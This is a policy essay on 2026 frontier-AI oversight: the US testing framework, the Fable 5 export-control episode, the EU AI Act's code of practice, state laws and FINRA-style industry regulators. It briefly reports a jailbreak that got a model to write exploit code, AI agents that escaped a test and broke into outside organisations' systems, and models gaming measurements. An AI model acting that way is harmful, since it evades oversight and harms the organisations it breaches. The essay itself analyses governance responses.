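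The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. This is a strange limit, because open models can't be recalled once released, which makes testing them beforehand more important. Open models also aren't far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The framework could do little about Chinese developers, but it could have invited American developers to submit open models for testing before release.

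### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Anthropic had already done much of what companies are expected to do under a voluntary system. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses.

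Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, even one employed by Anthropic in the United States, could use either model. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

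Lutnick relied on export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

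The department regularly sends such "is-informed" letters to chip exporters, but they normally concern particular foreign customers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The legal theory was also new, since the department had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

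Section 3(c) of the executive order didn't help Anthropic, because it limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves any power a department already has under other laws.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the danger was. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons at the time, so outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

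The restrictions ended through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

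Lutnick attached conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The Miami Herald quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is how a licensing authority would describe its work.

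Two White House offices asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Officials approved customers case by case.

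OpenAI complied, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending computer networks, and should not become the long-term default. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared the model after further tests and talks, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July.

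OpenAI called its own case voluntary, and no known legal order compelled it. But it received the request while its competitor's best models were offline under a power that the Commerce Department could presumably have used again. In late June 2026, OpenAI could not have known what would happen if it refused, so it could not have known whether the request was really voluntary. In the American system, companies give their models to the testers voluntarily, but the government can then impose restrictions without their consent. Anthropic chose to let officials test Fable, but it had no choice about taking the model away from foreign users.

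Export control was also poorly suited to the job, because the letter's terms barred the British officials who had helped test Fable but allowed American criminals to use it. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the letter covered.

### Whether agreement is enough

Speed is the best argument for testing by agreement. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations before anyone introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The government and a company can also rewrite their agreement when the technology changes, while a statute may stay unchanged for years.

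Supporters also point to trust, since companies hand over unannounced models with the safeguards off and may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. After the Fable episode, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models, lend them technical staff and computing power, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. A law could require much of this, but it would be harder to require engineers to mention odd results that nobody asked about.

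However, a company can stop cooperating even without leaving the agreement, for example by delivering a model late or sending an early checkpoint. The usual reply is that the government can apply pressure in other ways. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists federal contracts, research funding and export controls among them. That pressure works best on companies that want federal business, and it depends on officials being willing to use it fairly.

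Secrecy is a second weakness. Some of it is sensible, because a published cyberattack test could help attackers judge and improve their own tools. But AISI has shown that a government can publish a test's design, scores and limits without releasing the answers. There is much less reason to hide the rules on who reviews a model, how long they have and whether a developer can appeal. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain such matters publicly, with a classified annex if necessary, which seems a reasonable division. Without a public explanation, customers may learn that a model went through government testing but not what the tests were or what counted as passing.

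The order also sets no consequence for a bad test result. A developer could learn that its model is dangerous, release it anyway and still comply with the order. The government did act in Fable's case, and defenders of the system can cite Fable's withdrawal as proof that it will act when it has to. But the letter followed a report by Amazon's researchers, and no published standard set out when such a report would justify a worldwide restriction.

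This also weakens the argument from trust. Anthropic had let officials probe its safeguards before launch and had said openly that some jailbreaks would probably get through. Three days after the release, it lost the use of both models over a jailbreak it considered minor. Another developer might reasonably decide to tell the government less. OpenAI and Anthropic both later asked for more predictability. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases, and Anthropic wanted binding regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer.

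## Rules drafted with the companies and enforced by a public regulator

The European Union already had a version of what OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for after the summer of 2026. Its AI Act sets binding duties, and the Act's voluntary code of practice is the fullest example of co-regulation in AI so far.

### What the act left open

Article 53 of the act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced abilities could cause harm on a large scale. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold Anthropic has proposed for the United States.

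Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It doesn't specify which tests to run, how long an outside tester needs, or how much remaining risk is too much. Legislators had reason to leave these details out, since a list of tests written in 2023 would have been outdated by 2026, but someone still had to write them.

The idea of a code came late in the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for the most capable models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The final act is a compromise that combines compulsory duties with an optional code. Companies had a reason to take part because the European Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had failed.

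### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to chair the drafting groups. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each from companies, academics and campaigners, and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. They didn't need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants disliked.

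The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. Its most demanding rule concerns outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model, with access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory could not find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

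### What signing changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta isn't on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

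Meta is still bound by the act. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, officials focus on whether the company is following the code. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the early period, even if they had not yet carried out every measure.

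However, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. A company might therefore sign the code, follow every measure and still lose a case, although the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

Signatories can withdraw at any time. They also have to sign again if the text changes, and the AI Office reviews the code at least every two years. Each revision therefore gives companies another chance to bargain over whether they sign.

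### The complaint about access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is based on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. It describes workshops where model developers met the chairs directly. Fifteen American companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves but could submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. Campaigners got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. One participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

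Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and told Euronews that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with a series of workshops open only to developers. Article 56 of the act provides a better defence, because it lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while campaigners, academics and others may "support the process". Developers are also the only companies that have to follow the safety rules, and they know how their models work.

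This justifies meeting the companies separately, but not keeping what they said from the other participants. Sources told the campaign groups that officials had promised to distribute minutes of the workshops but didn't. With the minutes, an academic could have checked a company's claim that a test was impossible.

The consultants the Commission hired to help run the process were also controversial because of their ties to technology companies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model developers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had Google and Meta as corporate members. The consultants reportedly organised meetings and summarised written comments, and a summary can leave out an awkward objection. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaign groups planned to complain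 to the European Ombudsman. However, a public administration professor whom the groups consulted said that such ties to technology companies don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

The companies' access may have grown as the deadline approached. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't identify the companies or the changes they obtained.

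### Whether the text got weaker

Some of the complaint can be checked by comparing the drafts. The clearest case of a provision that was weakened after companies attacked it is the one on discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk that every signatory had to look for. Google and Microsoft argued in lobbying papers, in identical wording, that it belonged among the optional risks. The third draft moved it there, so a developer would have to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

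That doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change. The companies also had a respectable legal argument, because the act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, and even a fairly weak model can discriminate illegally. However, ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that in March 2025 members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

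The rule on outside evaluation became stricter between the second and third drafts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considered the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft" overall, but welcomed the changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from independent assessment. Some in the industry had objected to giving evaluators so much time, computing power and access, and wanted the code to recognise bug bounties and research after release instead. The final rule still requires deep access before release. But the exception for developers who can't find an evaluator is a weak point, because a company has some control over how early and how hard it looks.

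The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attached performance indicators to its measures so that officials could tell whether a company had done enough. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped the indicators, told readers not to expect them in the final version, and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. One reason to drop them is that a fixed indicator can go out of date as quickly as a fixed test. But without one, a company and an official can read the same report and disagree about whether it shows compliance.

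The safety chapter's chairs defended the result in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They cited "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. That may be true, since no other government had a comparable text, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint about particular provisions. The chairs signed confidentiality declarations that run until July 2030, so they can't give details of the drafting before then without the AI Office's permission.

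On this evidence, the companies influenced the code but didn't control it. They seem to have pushed hardest where money was at stake. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

### What the AI Office can do

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office received documents from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice". If they aren't enough, the Office now has four stronger tools.

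- It can demand documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the law as amended to July 2026, requires each request to state its purpose, its legal basis and a deadline. The scientific panel that advises the Office can also trigger a request.
- It can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it.
- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
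- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion, about four times what the company would pay for a year-long violation under the FRONTIER Act. It can fine companies for refusing access or giving misleading answers, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. A developer that refuses European testers therefore risks a large fine, whereas CAISI has to rely on the developer's agreement. The Commission's *Article 101* gives the company a right to reply to preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before it lost the use of Fable 5.

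An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. But enforcement against model developers began on schedule on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

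### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 1 September it had written to more than 30 companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, and that the Commission described them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

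Regnier was blunter on 11 September, when a journalist asked about the OpenAI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. He said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

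In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The requests concerned the OpenAI agent that escaped a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and the Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies had first volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. The Office's legal power mattered here, because under a voluntary system the companies could have declined to hand over more.

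The act may not cover these incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of models that escape a testing environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the act's reach. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it's debatable whether a test that was supposed to stay sealed off, and didn't, counts as real-world testing. The Commission can argue that a developer's duty to manage systemic risk lasts for a model's whole life. If it loses that argument, its powers would be weakest during the months when a developer is using a model like Heron internally but no customer has it.

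Europe's rules would otherwise handle Heron fairly well on paper. Northmere would have to notify the Commission once it knew training would pass 10^25 operations, so officials would know about the model before the company's staff began using it. If Northmere had signed the code, independent evaluators would get both the finished model and a version without the leaky filter. The AI Office could also demand Heron for its own tests, although only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Northmere wouldn't need anyone's approval to release Heron on 1 July.

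### New York and California

In New York, large developers write their own frameworks instead of following a common code. Under S. 8828, the final version of the RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the filings and can make rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers and charges them for the cost of supervision, and it will do the same with frontier developers.

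A company can't withhold its share of the costs to punish the office for a critical report, as it might with a voluntary contribution. The office also depends less on the state's annual budget. It knows from registration whom to bill and whom to call when something goes wrong.

New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is useful if a stolen model is circulating, but the first report will often be incomplete. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum first penalty would equal about ten and a half minutes of sales.

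California's SB 53 imposes similar duties but creates no dedicated regulator. Developers must report incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which gives the state a source of information besides companies' own filings.

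| | European Union | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed safety rules | Independent chairs, with companies and others commenting | Each developer, in its own framework | Each developer, in its own framework |
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Can officials demand a model for testing? | Yes | No | No |
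| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

New York and California didn't invite companies to draft an official code, so neither state has had a dispute over who could join the workshops. But in Europe Google had to persuade 13 independent experts to make a risk optional, while in either state it can decide many such questions in its own framework, as long as the framework covers what the statute requires.

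### Where company knowledge helps

Developers know things that an outside drafter can't easily find out, such as how many days a serious biological test takes, which measurements a model has learned to game, and how to let an evaluator inspect a model without exposing it to theft. A rule written without this knowledge may require a test that doesn't work. Companies should therefore have a large part in drafting test methods, access procedures and timetables, preferably through written submissions that are published with trade secrets removed. Independent evaluators, who have done similar work elsewhere, can then challenge a claim that something is impossible.

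Companies have no special insight into which harms the public should care about, how much risk is acceptable or when a developer deserves an exemption, and they have a direct financial interest in the answers. Google may well know more than anyone else about how its models discriminate, and officials should ask it, but whether checks for discrimination should be compulsory is a separate question. Legislators or the regulator should decide such questions before the technical drafting starts, so that companies can't reopen them during discussions of test methods.

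Europe's process mixed the two, and the need for signatures made this worse. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the big companies the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to give them enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating the strength of its position, because it could make the code the official measure of compliance without the companies' consent. Meta's behaviour partly supports them. The company announced in February 2025, months before the final text existed, that it wouldn't sign, so softening a particular clause was unlikely to win it over.

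The Commission can reduce this leverage before the next review by making sure that companies that refuse to sign the code face more than extra paperwork. For example, it could evaluate their models first, and publish its reasons whenever it accepts an alternative to one of the code's measures.

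## An industry-funded body under government supervision

American brokerage firms must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company that they pay for and partly run. A firm that breaks those rules can lose the right to trade. Europe's code of practice for AI, by contrast, is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. In the summer of 2026 Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury Secretary all backed a body similar to FINRA for frontier AI.

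### How FINRA works

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. Its members, about 3,000 firms, pay levies that depend mainly on their revenue, their trading and the number of staff they register. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget (FINRA, 2026), which reduces the temptation to fine more firms to balance its budget.

FINRA's staff draft its rules, but changing them generally requires the consent of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. In January 2026, FINRA proposed changes to its rules on underwriting and private placements. The SEC began the process with its *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) and issued another release on the filing on 23 April, three months after FINRA submitted it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules without a proposal from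 FINRA.

Once a rule is in force, FINRA's examiners inspect members' records and question their staff. If they find a violation, the firm can settle or contest the case before a hearing panel. A firm that loses can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Penalties range from fines to expulsion, which forces most brokers to close.

In *Reforming FINRA*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burton (2017) complained that FINRA is neither a true self-regulator nor a government agency, and lacks the due process and transparency people expect of a regulator. Stoltmann and Edwards argued in *FINRA Governance Review*, a paper for an association of investors' lawyers, that the securities industry still has substantial control over FINRA. Both complaints could be right, because a private regulator can be too close to the big firms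 on its board and still treat a small firm unfairly.

### Why the government has to approve the rules

When a private company makes binding rules for an industry, some firms govern their competitors. American courts limit this through the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may let a private body help regulate only if a government agency keeps the final say.

The doctrine goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers, together with representatives of the miners, fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck the law down, objecting that it gave some producers power over rivals whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later the Court upheld a different coal law, under which producers' boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

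It is less clear how much control the agency needs. In 2022 an appeals court held that the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over a private safety authority that Congress had created for horse racing, because the commission had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and could not rewrite it. Within weeks Congress gave the commission power to change the authority's rules. Appeals courts have since disagreed over whether the authority may enforce its rules itself. In a similar case in 2024, another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

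For AI, a private body could write a rule on, say, how long a filter must withstand attack, but the rule could bind developers only after officials approved it. Congress couldn't simply give the decisions of the companies' own association the force of law. A body with no government supervisor can enforce a contract its members have signed, but it has no power over a developer that never joined.

However, the doctrine doesn't guarantee careful review. Courts have mostly looked at whether an agency has the authority to refuse a rule, and an agency without experts may approve whatever it receives. So even with a supervised body, the government still needs people who understand frontier models.

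### The AI versions of 2026

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contains the most detailed design. All companies with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join the body, whose staff would examine how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Every model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including models that only the developer's own staff use.

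Thomas would form the supervisor from part of CAISI, moving its model testing and interagency coordination into a new regulator within the Commerce Department and leaving its work on standards and foreign models with NIST. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would try to agree on a remedy. If they couldn't, the case would go to formal adjudication, with appeals to the body's board, the supervisor and a federal court. The body would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would deal with large fines and orders to suspend a model.

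He also wants each developer to appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body before they could sign off on a test. Officers would risk losing their licence if they approved a bad test, but would keep it if they changed employer. They would form a committee that could go directly to the board, so a warning could reach outsiders without going through the chief executive.

Google's version, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), is more cautious. It would begin with attestations and audits of procedure, and tests of the models' actual safety would follow once the FARO had adopted technical standards. Google suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Google cites FINRA and the American Medical Association as precedents. The AMA is an odd choice because state licensing boards decide who may treat patients, and doctors can practise without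 joining the association.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further in a personal essay in July. Under his plan, developers would voluntarily give a standards body their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026.

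A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report, which Claims Journal republished, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and the President had not yet seen it. Wall Street firms would help set the safety standards, since banks worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Nobody had explained who would pay for the regulator or what it would test. The SEC knows how to supervise private regulators, but, as Thomas points out, it has neither the technical staff nor the security clearances to judge a test for biological weapons.

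| Design | Government supervisor | Board | Tests before release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | New regulator built from CAISI | Independent governors outnumber industry by two or three | Compulsory, including for internal models | Binding |
| Google's FARO | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | Independent and industry members, proportions unstated | By the developer, with outside audits of procedure at first | Binding |
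| Hassabis | Federal government, agency unstated | Independent majority | By the body, for up to 30 days | Voluntary, then binding |
| Bessent plan | SEC | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Companies' own authority | None | Undecided | Standards for outside testers, with its own testing undecided | None |

Heron, the invented model with the leaky filter, would be checked differently under each of the first three proposals. Under Thomas's rules, Northmere would need to have it tested before staff began using it on 1 February. Hassabis's testers might receive it on 1 June, a month before release, which should be long enough to find a hole that a skilled person could find in an afternoon. Under the early FARO, Northmere would sign an attestation and release the model, and an auditor would later read a standard set of documents, so it's possible that no outsider would ever try the filter.

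### The authority the companies are planning for themselves

The administration's plan stalled over the summer. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the White House, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

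On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It had not publicly launched by early December.

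The fullest account of the authority's intended work is *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job and wanted to add to its tests, but they hadn't worked out how to divide the work.

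Candidates for its leadership reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran Biden's science office; and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. It had also not defined the authority's enforcement powers, which matter far more than who runs it. An authority that can only expel members has little leverage, because an expelled developer could keep selling its models.

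Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. The founders could therefore write rules that suit closed models sold over the internet and are expensive for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest too, but competitors who agree on when to release their products may break antitrust law, which is why Thomas wants Congress to grant an exception for safety coordination.

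Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the President use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would protect them from antitrust liability. The developers could draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that followed them. This would put the companies' authority under government supervision without a new statute, though a developer with no interest in federal contracts could still ignore the agreement.

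The administration chose a looser arrangement, the White House accord of September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". If the new authority opens in 2027, the accord's signatories should already have hired the auditors that the authority is meant to certify.

American stock exchanges are also private self-regulatory organisations under the SEC, and one of them, the small Long-Term Stock Exchange, has already asked the SEC to approve AI standards. These would require a yearly independent examination and public reports on companies' AI safeguards. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced the filing on 1 December. But a company can avoid an exchange's standards by listing its shares elsewhere, whereas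 FINRA's members have no alternative body to join.

### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has seats for 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and its chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. According to FINRA, the board appoints the rest from candidates chosen by its nominating committee. Governors serve three-year terms, generally no more than two in a row.

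The public majority grew out of a 1996 SEC finding that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly and had let the market's dominant traders influence its regulatory work. The SEC imposed 14 undertakings on the association, one of which required substantial public representation.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, reversing the current public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) puts the public share of those seats between 41.7% (five public seats to seven industry seats) and 47.4% (nine to ten). The industry could also hold the majority on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy, but the audit committee would keep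 its public majority.

FINRA argues that the association's 2006 sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict behind the 1996 order, and that staff and independent adjudicators now handle enforcement. The first point is fair. But if industry governors controlled both the nominating committee and the board, they could choose the public governors who are supposed to check them. Anyone copying FINRA for AI should copy its current board and put the public majority in the statute, so that the body can't ask its supervisor to drop the requirement 30 years later.

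Thomas proposes a board slightly more independent than FINRA's present one. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor. He favors this removal rule partly because the President can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies. Member companies would elect the industry governors rather than each having a seat, which would make the board too large and let a single company push rules that hurt its rivals.

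Thomas's nomination rule is more doubtful. A new independent governor would need majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas thinks this would produce governors whom the industry respects. But on a board with five independent governors and three from industry, two industry governors could block every candidate, and if two independents left, the board would be tied at three to three. The statute could prevent the tie by keeping departing governors in office until the board replaces them. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) has a similar provision for its elected governors.

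FINRA also has thousands of members, so even a large broker has limited influence in an election. A frontier AI body might start with half a dozen members. Three companies that already work together could then probably win most of the industry seats, whatever the voting system. The independent majority is therefore more important than it is at FINRA.

### A levy on computing

Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Every AI company that rents American data centres, including foreign companies, would then contribute, and no single developer could threaten the budget by withholding its fee. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate, and the supervisor would approve the budget. A 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's current allocation, for every $100 billion spent on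 computing.

A levy on sales of computing would miss some of the largest developers because they own their data centres. Google, for example, trains Gemini on its own chips, so the levy would fall on smaller competitors that rent. To close this gap, the law would have to put a value on computing that a company uses itself. A developer could also train its models abroad. Still, computing is easier to measure than danger, and a levy would spread the bill more widely than a fee on members would. A separate problem is whether a regulator funded by the industry can stay independent of it.

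### When the body does nothing

A private regulator's easiest course is to write one set of adequate rules and stop. Two government supervisors have different powers to deal with this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the private body that writes reliability rules for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the stronger power to add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises.

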